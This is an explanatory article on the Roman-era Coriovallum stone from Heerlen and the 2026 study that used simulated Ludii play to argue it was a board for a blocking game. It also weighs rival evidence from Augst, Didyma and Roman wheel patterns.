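# The Coriovallum stone and the claim that it is the earliest known blocking game

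## What a blocking game is, and what was found at Coriovallum

The Coriovallum stone is a small block of limestone from Heerlen, in the south-east of the Netherlands, with a pattern of straight lines cut into its upper face. Heerlen stands on the remains of Coriovallum, a Roman town in the province of Germania Inferior. The stone is object 04433 in the town's Het Romeins Museum, where Walter Crist, an archaeologist at Leiden University who specialises in ancient games, came across it in 2020 and did not recognise the pattern. Crist, Piette and colleagues (2026), in *Ludus Coriovalli*, concluded that the stone was most likely a game board, and that the wear on it best fits a blocking game, in which a player wins by leaving the opponent unable to move. The paper's title, Latin for "the game from Coriovallum", is a modern name for the reconstructed game, as no ancient name is known.

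Historians had documented blocking games in Europe only from the Middle Ages onwards, so universities and newspapers presented the stone as the earliest one known. How much of that claim is true depends partly on what counts as a blocking game.

### Blocking games and their neighbours

In the strict sense, a blocking game is a board game without captures that a player wins by leaving the opponent with no legal move. Pong Hau K'i, a children's game from China that Koreans know as Ou-moul-ko-no, is about as small as such a game can be. Its board is a square with both diagonals drawn in and one side left out. It has five playing sites (points where a piece can stand), at the corners and the centre, joined by seven lines. Each player has two stones. In NRICH's *Two Stones*, a version for schools, one player's stones start at the top of the board and the other's at the bottom, so the first move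 has to be to the centre. The players then take turns sliding a stone along a line to the one empty site, and whoever cannot move loses.

Only one blocked position is possible in this game, apart from its mirror image. Suppose the top side is missing, the top left corner is empty, and Black's stones are on the two right-hand corners. Lines run from the empty corner only to the centre and the bottom left corner. If White holds both of those points, neither black stone can reach the empty corner, and Black loses even though no stone has been captured. Two careful players can always avoid this position, so a game between them never ends.

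Many European blocking games give one player more pieces than the other. In haretavl, a Danish name for a family of Scandinavian and Baltic games, usually three hounds try to trap one hare. The Italian gioco dell'orso, or "bear game", usually has three hunters and one bear. The player with more pieces wins by blocking the other. The player with fewer often has no winning condition, so in gioco dell'orso the players swap roles and compare how long each lasted as the bear.

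*Foundations of Digital Archæoludology* (2019), which sets out a research programme for studying old games by computer, classifies traditional games by what the players are trying to do. It lists haretavl among the "blockade games", separately from merels, the family that includes nine men's morris. Merels is an alignment game, which a player wins by getting pieces in a row. In the smallest versions, each player has three pieces. The players take turns placing them, then move them until someone has three in a row.

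Capture games are less like blocking games. A draughts player normally wins by taking the other side's pieces, as in the Roman soldiers' game, ludus latrunculorum. A draughts player who cannot move also loses, so the strict definition of a blocking game has to exclude captures. In a race game, such as backgammon, players move pieces along a fixed track, usually by throwing dice. *General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions* (2021) reports a cluster of 85 games with both track and dice in Ludii, the software and database of traditional games that Crist's team later used to study the stone.

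The distinction between blocking games and hunt games is less clear. A hunt game has unequal sides, and many pieces try to trap one or a few. Often the hunted piece can capture its pursuers. In the Chinese tiger game, a single tiger plays against eighteen men and removes them by jumping over them, and fox and geese works similarly. A hunt game without captures is also a blocking game, so haretavl can fairly be called both. *AI ontdekt dat Romeinse steen uit Heerlen een strategisch bordspel is*, an article in the Dutch popular science magazine KIJK, uses "jachtspellen" (hunt games) for the whole type. The term fits the theme but doesn't convey the rule that matters for this history, that no piece ever leaves the board.

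The comparison with tic-tac-toe is wrong. Scientific American's *Rules of mysterious ancient Roman board game decoded by AI* gives tic-tac-toe as an example of a blocking game, and Semafor's *Researchers use AI to decode ancient Roman board game* (2026), which drew on it, invites readers to imagine a more sophisticated tic-tac-toe. The confusion also appears outside this story, and may predate it. Rahimpour's *Pong Hau K'i*, an entry in a mathematical reference work, calls that game "tic-tac-toe-like". Tic-tac-toe players do block, in the everyday sense of filling a square the opponent needs, but the marks never move, nobody loses for lack of a move, and a player wins by getting three in a row. Science News' *AI helps archaeologists solve a Roman gaming mystery* names Go and dominoes as modern blocking games. Go is no better an example, since its players capture stones and compete for territory.

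The distinction between blocking games and alignment games, such as tic-tac-toe, matters to whether the find is new. Crist and colleagues note that people have played alignment games since at least the Roman era. If tic-tac-toe counted as a blocking game, a Roman blocking game would not be surprising.

### Object 04433

The stone measures 212 × 145 × 71 mm and weighs 3.38 kg. It is white Jurassic limestone from the quarries at Norroy, in north-eastern France. Somebody worked it on every side, gave it an elliptical outline with a slight bevel, and finished the top more smoothly than the rest.

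The stone is made of Norroy limestone, which is odd for an object of this size. Norroy limestone is white, smooth and fairly soft, and builders in the northern provinces used it in place of marble for large pieces. At Coriovallum, it was used for pillars, inscriptions and funerary monuments. The townspeople used Kunrader limestone, from a quarry less than 5 km away, for the bricks in their walls and foundations. Crist and colleagues therefore doubt that the stone was ever a brick, and think someone made it to show the lines on top.

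Leiden University's *Researchers crack the rules of unknown board game from the Roman period* describes those lines as a rectangle containing four diagonals and one straight line. On the stone, some lines run outside the main rectangle, and it is hard to tell whether the carver meant the diagonals and the central line to meet at one playing site in the middle or at three. Crist and colleagues identified six possible boards. They lean towards the one that treats the outlying lines as mistakes and has a single site in the middle, partly because a Roman counter would have covered all three sites at once, leaving its position open to dispute. They knew of no other artefact with the same pattern.

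The surface along one of the diagonals is visibly smoother than the surrounding stone. The inner edge of this smooth band runs parallel to the line, 16 to 18 mm from it. A depth map made from photographs shows that the surface is also slightly lower around other lines. Under the microscope, the grains in the smooth band look levelled, as if something harder had rubbed against them. Glass and stone counters from Coriovallum are up to 20 mm across, and the team thinks players made the band by sliding such counters along the line. In simulated play, nine configurations matched the uneven wear, and all nine were blocking games.

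### How old it is, and how anyone knows

The museum's archives record little about the find beyond its location, Heerlen. Leiden University dates the discovery to the late nineteenth or early twentieth century. Nobody can link the stone to a dated layer, coin or potsherd, so in principle it could come from any time between the town's foundation under Augustus (27 BC–AD 14) and AD 476.

Crist and colleagues use the stone's material to narrow down the date. Norroy limestone was normally used for large ornamental work, and this piece is small, so somebody probably cut it down from something bigger. Reshaped architectural stone, or spolia, is characteristic of the late Roman period, which they put at c. AD 250–476, when the inhabitants turned part of the town centre into a fortified settlement. They therefore argue that somebody likely reshaped and incised the stone at that time.

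The argument is reasonable but loose. It establishes when people at Coriovallum commonly recut old masonry, not when somebody recut this piece, and it depends on the shaping and the lines dating from the same occasion. Roman masonry stayed available for reuse long after the Romans had gone. A medieval date would undermine the claim that this is the earliest known blocking game, because historians already knew of blocking games from that period. Counters from the town make a Roman date more plausible, but they are only typical examples. According to a caption in Smithsonian magazine's *This Ancient Roman Game Board Was a Mystery*, the pieces in the museum's photographs were not found with the stone.

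Other sources give different dates. Leiden University says the stone was worked 1,500 to 1,700 years ago, which is close to the paper's range. Éric Piette, the second author, arrived at roughly AD 200 to 400, according to *How a Belgian researcher reconstructed a nearly 1.800-year-old Roman board game*. Maastricht University's *Thanks to AI, we can play a Roman game again* describes the stone as nearly 2,000 years old. In September 2026, when the magazine Quest nominated the research for a public prize, Leiden University's *Onderzoek naar Romeins bordspel genomineerd voor 'Onderzoek van het jaar'* (2026) called the game two thousand years old. Taken literally, that would date the game to the founding of the town, which the paper does not support, so the figure is probably just a round number for "Roman".

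Anita Rieche published the stone as a game board in 1984, in a book on Roman children's and parlour games, decades after it came out of the ground. Popular Science's *Mystery stone is actually ancient Roman board game* and New Atlas' *Ancient Roman board game stumped experts for decades* both wrongly date its excavation to that year. The error matters because a reader would expect a 1980s excavation to have recorded the layer the stone came from, and the stone has no such record. It also makes the idea that the stone was a game board look newer than it is. In 2026, Crist and colleagues added a test of that idea and a proposal about the kind of game.

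### Earliest of what?

Crist and colleagues write in their abstract that the wear favours blocking games, "potentially extending the time depth and regional use of this game type". They add in the text that other interpretations of the stone "cannot be entirely ruled out". The announcements made stronger claims. Antiquity's press release, *AI simulation helps calculate the rules of an unknown Roman board game* (2026), reports that the researchers concluded this was a kind of game "previously unknown in Europe until the Middle Ages", and describes the object as "indeed" a Roman board game. Leiden University also wrote that the study shows the object is a Roman board game. Maastricht University quoted Karen Jeneson, the museum's curator and a co-author of the paper, as saying that the team had found no alternative explanation and that "the stone really is a board game".

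The bb.lv article *A Mysterious Stone from the Netherlands* (2026) overstated the finding by presenting the game as the first of its kind and five to seven centuries older than any other. But La Nación's *Una piedra romana y la inteligencia artificial revelan cómo pudo jugarse* kept both of the paper's reservations, about the function of the stone and about the history of the genre.

These accounts use "earliest" for different claims that need different evidence. Crist himself told Scientific American that the stone is the earliest example of such a game in Europe. The boards it would have to predate are medieval. Crist and colleagues cite a haretavl board from tenth- or eleventh-century Dublin and another from fourteenth-century Latvia, each on the same object as a board for nine men's morris. A late Roman stone would be between four and nine centuries older than the Dublin board, so "several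 centuries" is right and bb.lv's figure is possible. Smithsonian magazine's "full millennium" is right only if the stone is compared with the Latvian board.

The paper also mentions some possible rivals from the Roman world. Roman-era boards scratched into stone at Rome, and at Didyma and Aphrodisias in Turkey, have the same geometry as later blocking games from France, Italy and Greece, but that doesn't show what people played on them. Véronique Dasen, an archaeologist at the University of Fribourg who took no part in the study, told Science News that there had been no evidence until now that the Romans knew this type of game, and that the results should make archaeologists look again at Roman graffiti.

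Semafor repeated Crist's claim without the words "in Europe", making it a claim about the whole world. The study provides no evidence on that broader claim, since the team took its candidate rules from games documented in Europe. Showing that the stone is the world's earliest blocking game would require dates for the Asian games and all the others. Those dates are not easy to find. Rahimpour, for example, describes Pong Hau K'i as ancient but gives no date.

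A separate claim is that the stone is the earliest physical evidence of a blocking game. *AI reconstructs the rules of a forgotten Roman game*, a post on the antiquity blog nunc.ch, says that pure blocking games had no clear material precedent in classical antiquity. This claim is only about surviving objects, so there could have been older games that nobody carved in stone. Crist and colleagues think this quite likely, since people often drew such boards on the ground and played with pebbles or seeds. The claim is also compatible with an ancient text that mentions blocked pieces. A narrow form of it could be true even if older boards exist, because a board's pattern and its wear are separate kinds of evidence, and the evidence for blocking at Coriovallum is the wear.

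Crist and colleagues argue that the stone was most likely a board for a blocking game, which would move the earliest evidence of such games in Europe from the Middle Ages back to the late Roman period. The rival view is that other Roman-era boards, such as those at Rome, Didyma and Aphrodisias that share the geometry of later blocking games, are already evidence of such games, so the stone is only a further example. A more cautious view withholds judgement because a single stone with no recorded context and no parallel for its pattern is not enough to establish what people played on it, or when.

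## The case that the stone held a blocking game

Crist and colleagues start from the wear, infer how people moved things across the stone, and then ask what game they were playing. Roman counters were flat discs or low domes of glass or stone. They are awkward to pick up and easy to push, so a player would naturally slide one along a line rather than lift it. Sliding hard counters over soft limestone would wear it down beside the lines, within about the width of a counter, which is where the smooth band lies.

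The microscope images suggest that the band is wear from use. It could in principle be left over from the making of the stone, since the maker finished the top more smoothly than the other sides, but the grains on the top are levelled only beside the lines. Elsewhere on the top, they are as rounded and uneven as those on the underside, and they look much like the surface of a Roman inscription in the same limestone. Someone grinding food or pigment would have had no reason to follow the lines. Crist and colleagues cannot exclude a few other non-gaming explanations, but sliding counters explain the position of the wear well.

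Luk van Goor, the conservator who scanned the stone, told Maastricht University that some lines are a fraction of a millimetre deeper than others, and he took this to mean that the deeper lines were used more. The difference in depth is weaker evidence, because a carver working by hand could easily have cut some lines deeper than others.

None of this identifies a game. But the wear is uneven, with one diagonal much smoother than the rest, and pieces move along different lines under different rules. So the team could play many games on the stone's pattern and look for those that would wear it in the same places. Crist said in Antiquity's press release that a match would both suggest rules and support the idea that the stone was a game board.

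### Candidate rules and simulated players

The candidates came from games that people are known to have played. The team searched the Ludii database for European games on boards with twenty or fewer playing sites and found essentially two kinds, blocking games and alignment games. Blocking games are rare in Europe, so the team also included those played on larger boards. Besides haretavl and gioco dell'orso, this added la liebre perseguida from Spain, to kinégi tou lagoú from Greece and jänes soppi from Estonia, in which the two players have equal numbers of pieces and try to block each other.

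Dennis Soemers, a co-author, told Maastricht University that the source material was about a hundred games that were medieval or older. The games may be that old, but the rules the team used come from nineteenth- and twentieth-century records, mostly Scandinavian.

The stone doesn't show which of the six boards the carver intended, how many pieces each player had, where the pieces started, or who moved first, so the team then varied all of these. Crist told Science News that they tried three pieces against two, four against two and two against two, among others. In some versions the pieces began on the board, and in others the players first placed them one at a time. This produced 130 configurations of board layout, starting position and rules, most of them variants of haretavl.

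Two copies of a game-playing program played 1,000 rounds of each configuration, with one second to choose each move. Ludii counted how often a piece travelled along each line over the 130,000 rounds. Matthew Stephenson, another co-author, said in Flinders University's *AI sheds light on an ancient gaming mystery* (2026) that the team changed the rules each time to see which movements would concentrate friction in the same places as on the stone.

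The program used Alpha-Beta search, a standard method for chess and similar games. It looks ahead through its own moves and the opponent's replies, and assumes that the opponent will choose the best reply. Once it finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it already has, it stops examining that move. With four moves available at every turn, there are about a million (4^10) possible lines of play over ten turns, and in the ideal case Alpha-Beta examines only about 2,000 of them.

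Ludii also offers UCT (Upper Confidence Bounds applied to Trees), which plays out sample games and spends most of its time on the moves that have done well so far. Crist and colleagues chose Alpha-Beta because it tends to play better in games this small and makes fewer unrealistic blunders.

### Matching the traffic to the wear

The board's symmetry complicates this comparison. In the four-against-two game, the rules and starting position are the same for the left and right halves of the board, so neither diagonal is strategically better than its mirror image. But a right-handed player may prefer the diagonal on the right, and players tend to repeat familiar sequences even when an equivalent one is available on the other side.

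The team dealt with this by reflecting or rotating the record of each round so that the busy parts lined up as closely as possible. This is a reasonable way to imitate habit, but it could also create a lopsided pattern by itself. However, eight of the nine configurations that matched do so with or without the adjustment.

The first filter was simple. The team kept a configuration only if at least one diagonal carried at least twice the average traffic. On a board with fifteen lines, the average line carries one-fifteenth of all moves (6.7%), so a diagonal needed 13.3% or more. The team then went through the survivors one by one and applied six criteria:

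1. A diagonal is among the busiest lines on the board.
2. It corresponds in position to the worn diagonal on the stone.
3. Nothing is busier than this diagonal except the side and bottom lines next to it, which lie so close that their wear would merge with its own.
4. The central line carries no more than average traffic, because the stone shows very little wear there.
5. Pieces use most of the board, with at most a third of the lines idle.
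6. Heavy traffic is acceptable at the corner across from the worn diagonal, where the microscope also showed some wear.

The third and sixth criteria are allowances that make a match easier. The fourth is the most demanding in principle, since the central line is the direct route across the board and a game could easily send many pieces along it. None of the six requires wear to be proportional to traffic. A match therefore means that pieces moved often along the expected lines and seldom along the central one, but not that the game would reproduce the stone's surface.

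### The nine matches

Nine configurations met all the criteria, and all nine are blocking games. Seven have four pieces against two and start with all the pieces on the board. The other two have three pieces against two, and one of these starts with an empty board.

The main strength of this result is that it doesn't depend on reading the stone's lines correctly. At least one blocking game matched on each of the six possible boards, so the result holds even if Crist and colleagues chose the wrong one. They also tested alignment games, and none matched on any board, although there were far fewer of them to test.

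The nine matches are less varied than their number suggests. The four-against-two versions differ in which player moves first, which sides the players start from, and where exactly the two pieces stand. People could have changed any of these between games and still worn down the same diagonal. Crist told Scientific American that the nine were all variations of one kind of blocking game, and the finding is best read as identifying that kind of game rather than one exact set of rules. All nine fit the criteria, although The Past's *Science Notes* presents four against two as the version that fits them best. The argument for four against two is that it matched most often and gave a playable game.

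The preference for board 6 rests partly on the same kind of argument. Board 6 produced three of the nine matches, all with four pieces against two, and every configuration on it that passed the first filter also passed the inspection by hand. The physical arguments are probably better. A Roman counter would have covered three separate sites at each end of the central line, and other ancient boards have stray lines like those outside the main rectangle. Crist and colleagues still do not rule out the other five boards.

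In *Ludus Coriovalli AI-Simulated Play*, Crist, Piette and colleagues (2024) deposited the data, the software and the 3D model of the stone in a public archive, so anyone who doubts the selection can repeat it.

### How to play Ludus Coriovalli

Board 6 has ten playing sites. Four are the corners of the rectangle, two are the midpoints of the short sides, and each long side has two more between its corners. Fifteen lines join them: ten around the edge, four diagonals, and the central line between the midpoints.

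```
a3 ---- b3 ---- c3 ---- d3
|     /            \     |
|   /                \   |
a2 -------------------- d2
|   \                /   |
|     \            /     |
a1 ---- b1 ---- c1 ---- d1
```

The labels come from Ajedrecista, who posted them in *OT* ("off topic"), a thread that De Groot opened on the computer-chess forum TalkChess in February 2026. The thread contains the fullest analysis of the game so far, though an informal one. Ajedrecista counted the same fifteen lines on the paper's drawing and found the same ten sites in the playable version on the Ludii website.

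Two lines lead out of a corner, three out of an inner point on a long side, and five out of a midpoint. The two midpoints are therefore the best positions for a piece, and the corners are the worst.

The larger side has four pieces, which start on the four points of one long edge, a1 to d1. The smaller side has two, which start on the far corners, a3 and d3. Maastricht University's *Speel als een Romein* (2026), a one-page set of rules whose title means "play like a Roman", calls the two sides the hunter and the prey. nunc.ch calls them hounds and hares.

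The players take turns moving one piece along a line to the next point, which must be empty. They may not jump over or capture pieces. On the Maastricht sheet the larger side moves first, while in the online Ludii version the smaller side does. A piece is shut in when every point next to it holds a piece from either side, and it is free again if one of those pieces moves away. The round ends only when both of the smaller side's pieces are shut in at the same time.

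In a single round, only the larger side has anything to win, so the match has a second round. The players count the larger side's moves, swap roles and play again, and whoever blocked the opponent in fewer moves wins the match. If they tie, they play again. The count gives the smaller side a reason to last as long as possible in each round, because each extra move it survives raises the opponent's total.

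This scoring has a precedent in gioco dell'orso, but wear on the stone cannot show how anyone kept score. The sheet also sets no limit on the length of a round and has no rule for when the larger side gets stuck. It lets players complicate the rules as they like.

### A round in eight moves

In this example the larger side moves first. Ajedrecista played it against the strongest level of the program on the nunc.ch website, and won.

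| Move | Larger side | Smaller side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b1 to a2 | d3 to d2 |
| 2 | a2 to b3 | a3 to a2 |
| 3 | a1 to b1 | d2 to d3 |
| 4 | d1 to d2 | d3 to c3 |
| 5 | d2 to d3 | c3 to d2 |
| 6 | d3 to c3 | d2 to d3 |
| 7 | c1 to d2 | a2 to a1 |
| 8 | b3 to a2 | blocked |

The decisive position arises after the larger side's sixth move. Its pieces stand on the four inner points, b1, c1, b3 and c3, while the smaller side holds both midpoints and every corner is empty. The smaller side must now move, although its placement looks like the best it could hope for. Its two pieces block each other along the central line and the larger side blocks all four diagonals, so it can only move into a corner.

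Whichever corner the piece moves into, the larger side moves onto the midpoint behind it and traps it. The other piece must then move into a corner too, where it is trapped in the same way. From this position the larger side wins in two moves against any defence. Chess players call this zugzwang, a position in which a player loses because they have to move.

The round also shows how the study's traffic count works. The players made fifteen moves on a board of fifteen lines, an average of one move per line. The diagonal between a2 and b3 had two moves, twice the average. The short line between d2 and d3 had four, because a piece of the smaller side kept moving in and out of that corner. Five lines, including the central one, had none.

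The study added up a thousand rounds for each configuration. A single round proves nothing about the stone, but it suggests why a blocking game might wear a board unevenly. Much of the play is moving pieces in and out of one cramped corner. A piece can use the central line only when it stands on one midpoint and the other is empty, and both players want to occupy the midpoints.

### Do people play it the way the software does?

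The simulations matter only if simulated and human play would wear the stone in similar ways. Crist and colleagues acknowledge that a program is designed to play as well as possible, while people also play for fun and respond to each other. They argue that human play should be closer to simulated play in a small blocking game than in a large game, because people find it easier to play well when a game is short and simple.

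In this game, the larger side's four pieces can occupy the ten sites in 210 ways, and the smaller side's two pieces can then occupy the remaining six sites in 15 ways. This gives 210 × 15 = 3,150 placements, or 6,300 positions once we include whose turn it is. Many placements are mirror images of each other, and Ajedrecista correctly reduced the 3,150 to 810 distinct ones.

Only 88 of the 3,150 placements are blocks. In 60 of them, the player with two pieces has put one in a corner and the other beside it on the long side, where they obstruct each other and the opponent needs only two pieces to complete the block. A beginner could learn to avoid that within a few rounds. The player with four pieces has even less to avoid, as they are blocked in only two placements, where all four pieces are on one long side and the opponent holds both midpoints.

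If the stone's maker intended three sites at each end of the central line, the board has fourteen sites and the number of placements rises to 45,045. A computer can still handle that many easily, though a person would find them harder to memorize.

Ajedrecista, who had been playing for only a few days, reported usually beating the online Ludii program in seven to nine moves as the larger side. When that program played both sides in twenty test games, the larger side needed between six and 25 moves, averaging just under thirteen. So an interested amateur can soon match a program at this game and probably outdo it. However, the online program uses UCT, which Crist and colleagues did not use because they considered it more prone to blunders, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the Alpha-Beta players in their study.

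Two players can also play equally well but move along different lines. In the zugzwang position above, the smaller side has four moves that lose equally fast, so a person chooses between them by habit and a program by however its programmer settled ties. The study's reflections and rotations deal only with choices that are mirror images of each other, and many equally good moves are not.

Scoring could also make a difference. Players who count moves will try to lose slowly, but a program that scores only wins and losses treats defeat in four moves the same as defeat in fourteen, and may lose quickly when it could have held out longer. Different programs do play this game differently. Ajedrecista set the Ludii and nunc.ch programs against each other in two rounds, and one needed six moves to win as the larger side while the other needed 23.

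The team knew about this kind of problem years before the paper appeared. *Report on the 2nd Digital Ludeme Project Workshop* (Browne, Piette and colleagues, 2022) summarises a talk by Crist on how etiquette guides people's play but not a program's. In another talk, Cameron Browne, who led the project, said that it needed human-like players more than superhuman ones. Crist also presented the Heerlen stone at the workshop as a test case with promising early results.

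The argument from small size works well for skill but less well for routes. Agreement between the matches supports it. The four-against-two game met the criteria with different players moving first and with different starting points, which suggests that the heavy use of the diagonal comes more from the shape of the board and the aim of blocking than from any one program's particular choices.

### Who wins with best play

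Nobody seems to have published a full solution, and Ajedrecista says the game is unsolved. All the evidence so far suggests that the larger side has the advantage. It won all twenty test games, and Ajedrecista expects that it can force a block within about eight moves. In *How a Belgian researcher reconstructed a nearly 1.800-year-old Roman board game*, Piette described the same imbalance in the study's own simulations. One simulated player kept winning, which at first looked like a fault but later helped persuade the team that the game gave its two players different aims.

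A reconstructed game can favour one side and still be plausible. In another of the 2022 talks, Crist said that some traditional games seem to favour one player on purpose, perhaps so that people of unequal skill can both have a chance. If the larger side can always win here, the players have to swap roles, because all that varies between rounds is how long the block takes.

A computer could settle the matter quickly by working backwards from the 88 blocks, which it would mark as won for the larger side. It would then mark any position with the larger side to move if at least one move leads to a marked position, and any position with the smaller side to move if every move does. It would repeat this until it found nothing new to mark. In the positions left unmarked, apart from the rare ones in which the larger side ends up stuck, the smaller side can avoid a block indefinitely.

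emarzion, in *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq*, did this for a related bear game with three hunters and one bear, and had a proof-checking program verify that the method gives correct answers. With only 6,300 positions, Ludus Coriovalli would be a small job.

Ajedrecista also tried three pieces against two on the ten-site board and could not find a forced win for the larger side. This may be because only 26 of the 2,520 placements are blocks. In all 26, the smaller side's pieces are either side by side at a corner or in the two corners of the same short side, and a careful player can avoid both arrangements much of the time. The study's two three-against-two matches were on other boards, so this doesn't count directly against them, but the larger side probably needs its fourth piece on the board that Crist and colleagues prefer.

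## The case that Roman blocking games were already known

In 2002 Ulrich Schädler, an archaeologist at the Swiss Museum of Games, suggested that people had played a blocking game in the Roman town of Augusta Raurica, now Augst in Switzerland. Excavators had found two sandstone plates there with lines cut into them. Schädler thought that if the plates were game boards, they were for something like gioco dell'orso, the Italian bear game. He gave his article a cautious title, "Bärenjagd in Augusta Raurica?" ("A bear hunt in Augusta Raurica?").

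Peter Michaelsen, a Danish parish priest who researches old board games, took the idea further in *Haretavl* (2009). He compared the Augst plates and a pattern from the temple of Apollo at Didyma with several games from modern Europe, and judged that people around the Mediterranean probably knew this type of game in antiquity. If so, the Heerlen stone is one more Roman blocking game, and perhaps not the oldest. Because the argument uses recorded games to interpret unexplained patterns, its strength depends on how closely the two resemble each other.

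### Gioco dell'orso

*Bear games*, by the Swedish games researcher Mats Winther, gives the rules and seven boards that he programmed for play on a computer. One player has three hunters and the other has a single bear. The players take turns moving one piece along a line to an adjacent empty site. Neither side can capture. The hunters win when the bear cannot move.

The round version of the board is a large circle with two lines crossing at its centre. A small circle surrounds the centre, and four half circles curve inwards from the rim, one around each end of the two lines. This gives 21 playing sites.

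| Playing sites | Number | Lines leading out of each |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1 | 4 |
| Small circle | 4 | 4 |
| Innermost points of the half circles | 4 | 4 |
| Rim | 12 | 3 |

Three hunters cannot block a bear that has four neighbouring sites, so they can trap it only on the rim. If the bear is at the top of the board, where one of the straight lines meets the rim, its three neighbours are the two ends and the innermost point of the half circle around it, and it loses once the hunters hold all three.

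The four pieces can stand on the board in 23,940 ways, and the bear is blocked in only twelve of them, one for each site on the rim. In Ludus Coriovalli, 88 of the 3,150 placements are blocks. The hunters in the bear game can still always win. The bear has to move every turn, even when it would be safer where it is, and Winther found that driving it to the rim could take as many moves as a game of chess.

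The hunters start either lined up together at one edge with the bear in the middle, or on three of the four sites around the bear. Michaelsen points out that both arrangements also occur in haretavl.

Good hunters always win, so the players swap roles and compare how long each lasted as the bear. Winther suggests that the game could also be decided by a move limit, say forty, after which the bear wins. Winther supposes that people used to play this way, possibly for money, but cites no record of such a rule. The computer version has a different rule, under which the hunters lose if the same position occurs three times.

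The evidence for the game itself comes from Piedmont, in north-western Italy. Michaelsen reports that people still play it in Forgnengo. Winther reports that elderly people elsewhere in the region know it and that its board appears among local rock carvings. Carlo and Luca Gavazzi published a book in 1997 on games in the carvings and graffiti of Piedmont, the Aosta Valley and Liguria. Two years later, Carlo Gavazzi and the French games historian Thierry Depaulis wrote about the bear game and its relatives in the article "L'orso e i suoi fratelli" ("The bear and its brothers"). A dated carving could show that the game is much older than these publications, but Winther gives no date for the carvings.

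### The French, Greek and Spanish games

In the French game, jeu des gendarmes et du voleur, gendarmes chase a thief. People played it in the 1950s in the Sologne, a region about 100 km south of Paris, and Bernard Edeine included it in his 1974 study of the region's traditions. Winther writes that people there still play it, but Michaelsen, who cites Edeine, mentions only the 1950s.

The Greek game, to kinégi tou lagoú ("the hare hunt"), is for three children. One plays the hare, another the hunter, and the third the hunter's two dogs. The hare starts in the centre, with the hunter and dogs on three of the four neighbouring sites, and opens the game by moving to the fourth. Maria Argyriadi described the game in a 1997 book on Greek childhood and later in a lecture.

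La liebre perseguida ("the pursued hare") is the earliest recorded of the four. P. Santos Hernández included it in a collection of games for Spanish schools, published between 1901 and 1904. Crist and colleagues group it with the others as a game in which the larger side wins by blocking the smaller, but they do not describe its rules separately.

Michaelsen treats the Italian, French and Greek games as variants of one game. All belong to a class that Depaulis calls "asymmetric blockade games", in which three to five pieces pursue a single piece that cannot capture them. Their boards typically have a circle in the middle and half circles along the edge of a larger circle or square. These boards have 21 to 41 playing sites, many more than most haretavl boards.

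That design is fairly elaborate, so the games in the three countries probably have a common source. All three countries were once Roman, which would fit a Roman source. But the records all date from the twentieth century, and books also spread children's games. Michaelsen's history of haretavl includes a Danish boys' book of 1862 that was translated or adapted from an English one. The modern games are therefore evidence that the type was widespread by the twentieth century, but older objects are needed to show that it was Roman.

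### The sandstone plates from Augst

The Augst plates are the best candidates. Excavators found them in fragments in 1962. According to Michaelsen, the pattern on one measures 24 × 40 cm and has 27 playing sites, and the pattern on the other measures 23 × 32 cm and has 21. Both patterns are rectangular, and Michaelsen compares them to the markings on a handball court. They are considerably larger than the Heerlen stone, which is about 21 cm long, and the board that Crist's team prefers for that stone has only ten playing sites.

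Michaelsen dates the plates to the third century but does not explain the basis for the date. It could be the layer the plates lay in, objects found with them, or the history of nearby buildings, and these would not be equally reliable. Even so, the plates have a recorded excavation and a known location within the town, whereas the Heerlen stone lacks both.

The plates' location also casts doubt on whether they were game boards, because they were near metal workshops. Michaelsen reports that they may have been some kind of casting mould, and that Schädler did not rule this out. Schädler therefore argued only that, if the plates were game boards, the game must have been of the bear-game type.

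Winther is more confident and calls the plates likely bear-game boards, "especially since they function so finely when tested". Winther's program needed many moves to win as the hunters on one of the two rectangular boards, though people found winning easier. Winther rates the other a good and interesting game.

If a pattern plays well, that is some evidence that its maker intended a game, because a random arrangement of lines might play hopelessly. However, people also play hopeless games. Michaelsen describes a haretavl board from Thy, in north-western Denmark, on which the four hounds have too great an advantage, and a round one from the island of Funen on which the hounds cannot catch the hare at all. Both come from records of games that people played. Michaelsen suggests that the children of Thy may have cared more about their board's beautiful pattern than its balance. If bad boards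 could stay in use in Denmark, a pattern at Augst that plays well is weaker evidence that its maker intended a game.

The Antiquity article doesn't mention the Augst plates, which is a notable gap because they are the most obvious rivals to the Heerlen stone. In the acknowledgements, the team thanks Schädler and Depaulis, who both knew about the plates, for conversations about alternative interpretations of the stone.

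### The graffiti at Didyma, Rome and Aphrodisias

A pattern scratched into the temple of Apollo at Didyma, on the west coast of Turkey, looks rather like a football. Michaelsen finds it very similar to the board for gioco dell'orso. Winther also included it among the bear boards, but called the carving clumsy. Olaf Höckmann discussed it in a 1996 article on the temple's board games.

The football-like pattern from the temple is probably the closest match in shape between a Roman-era pattern and a recorded blocking game, but it is much harder to date than the Augst plates. People could have carved it at any time while the stone was exposed. Schädler (2018), in *Encore sur la « marelle ronde »*, illustrates another pattern from the same temple, a spoked wheel with three Christian crosses around it, so people were still carving the temple after Christianity had reached it. Michaelsen calls the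 football-like pattern a presumed ancient board, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

Crist and colleagues also cite patterns at Rome and at Aphrodisias, in south-western Turkey, but do not say which pattern matches which modern game or how old each pattern is. For Aphrodisias they cite Charlotte Roueché's survey of "late Roman and Byzantine" boards, some of which may therefore be later than the Heerlen stone.

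The Ludii Portal database, which supplied the rules for the simulations, has an entry for one of Roueché's boards. *Evidence for Round Merels* describes a circle with eight spokes in the street paving at the Theatre Baths of Aphrodisias, dated between AD 250 and 550. The database assigns the carving to round merels, an alignment game. Crist's team may have meant a different pattern. If they meant this one, their article and the database connect the same carving with two different kinds of game.

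### The wheel pattern

Spoked wheels like the one at Aphrodisias are very common. Schädler calls a circle with four lines crossing at its centre the most common pattern cut into the marble paving of Roman towns. If wheels were boards for a blocking game, such games would have been among the most popular in the Roman world, and the Heerlen stone would add very little to the evidence for them.

The wheel designs were usually explained as boards for round merels, a circular form of three men's morris. Schädler traces the idea to about 1900, when archaeologists applied it to a wheel some 60 cm across in the forum at Timgad, in Algeria. In 1913 the games historian Harold Murray put the wheel next to the square board but admitted that its purpose was unknown. Carl Blümlein published rules for round merels in 1918, adapting an example that another writer had devised for the square board. His rules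 were so convincing that in 1927 Hans Lamer described round merels as the only ancient board game whose rules had survived. Museums still teach the game to children.

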